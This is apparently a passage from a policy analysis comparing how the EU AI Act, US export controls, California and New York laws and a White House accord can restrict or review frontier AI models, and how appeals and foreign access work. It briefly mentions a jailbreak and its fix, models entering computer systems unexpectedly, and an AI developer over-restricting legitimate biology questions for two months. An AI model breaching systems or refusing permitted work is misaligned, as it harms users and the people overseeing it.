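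| US export controls | In force | In effect, by requiring a licence for foreign users |
| June executive order | Framework finished in August | No, the review is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, it requires a safety plan and disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it requires a safety plan and disclosure |
| White House accord | Signed in September, with deadlines to January 2027 | No, it provides for internal controls and audit |

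#### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the clearest power to intervene. Under the AI Act, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. They can release a model without the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand information and run its own evaluation of a model. It can then ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

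The Commission could tell Anthropic to block exploit writing in Europe. It would have to give reasons and, except in urgent cases, hear the company first. Anthropic could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These are roughly the protections Anthropic said were missing in June, when it called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These steps take time, so the Commission would have to rely on the exception for urgency to act within hours, as the Commerce Department did.

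#### State laws

California considered a stronger law before it passed the present one. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

SB 53, which he signed the next year, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company still writes the promises and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

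The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These laws could affect what a developer decides even without a power to block releases. A company that has to publish its assessment of a model has a reason to fix an embarrassing problem first. Regulators and courts can also use the published record if something goes wrong.

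#### The White House accord

At the end of September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed on an AI accord that he described as morally binding. Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of its board should also have met by then to review its compliance.

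The controls are mainly meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They address faults like the one that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and affect which questions a customer may ask less. The companies choose and hire the auditors, so the critics' doubts about embedded evaluators apply to these auditors too.

#### What no measure covers

None of these measures deals with restrictions that are too broad. The European Commission can tell a developer to add a safeguard, but the AI Act doesn't entitle a cancer researcher to the answers that a safeguard blocks. Public bodies thus have almost no power over companies that withhold too much. If lawmakers gave regulators more power only over companies that release too much, companies would probably restrict their models more heavily, since they could get into trouble only for restricting them too little.

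The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put oversight of leading models under a civilian-led federal framework. Trahan, its co-sponsor, argued in August that this oversight belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security apparatus.

### Reasons, appeals and users abroad

On 12 June the government moved faster than most companies do, although Amodei has compared political institutions to a slow-moving tree. Fable 5 went offline the same evening, but lifting the order took longer. Anthropic was also slower to loosen its own restrictions than to impose them. It blocked most biology questions on the first day and took two months to let school-level ones through reliably. In both cases, the people who imposed the restriction were little affected by it, so they had less reason than customers to hurry to lift it.

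The June cases also show that no single institution had all the expertise. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, Anthropic built the new classifier, and government testers checked it. Anthropic could not have provided a credible outside check on its own repair, but the government lacked the ability to repair the model and had no obvious advantage over independent specialists in judging how much the jailbreak mattered.

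Anthropic explained its restrictions, in Fable 5's system card, in far more detail than the US government explained its order. But a company can choose what to disclose, as Anthropic did when it hid a limit on help with AI development. A public body can be legally required to explain its decisions, as the Commission is, but the laws the US government was acting under require much less explanation.

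There were only weak ways to appeal decisions by either Anthropic or the government. Anthropic reviews its own refusals, and when the government acted against the company, its executives went to Washington to negotiate. They could have sued, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual judicial review of government agencies, which leaves narrower arguments, such as that an order violates the constitution. Negotiation worked for Anthropic, which had money, lawyers and a famous product. A small developer would have had much less to bargain with. The customers of both companies had no part in the talks.

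Foreign users were in the weakest position. Anthropic's rules allowed a hospital in Canada to buy Fable 5 on the same terms as one in Boston, but the June order made access depend on nationality, regardless of what the hospital wanted the model for or how carefully it had behaved. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only US organisations got it. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the international members of Project Glasswing, some of whom had been using such models to repair their systems.

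Axios reported in August that, under the voluntary framework, it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. People in other countries can't vote for the officials who decide this, just as they can't choose Anthropic's directors. Their own governments can only partly make up for this lack of influence. The EU can restrict an American model it considers too dangerous for Europeans, but the AI Act gives it no way to obtain one that the US government has decided to withhold from them.
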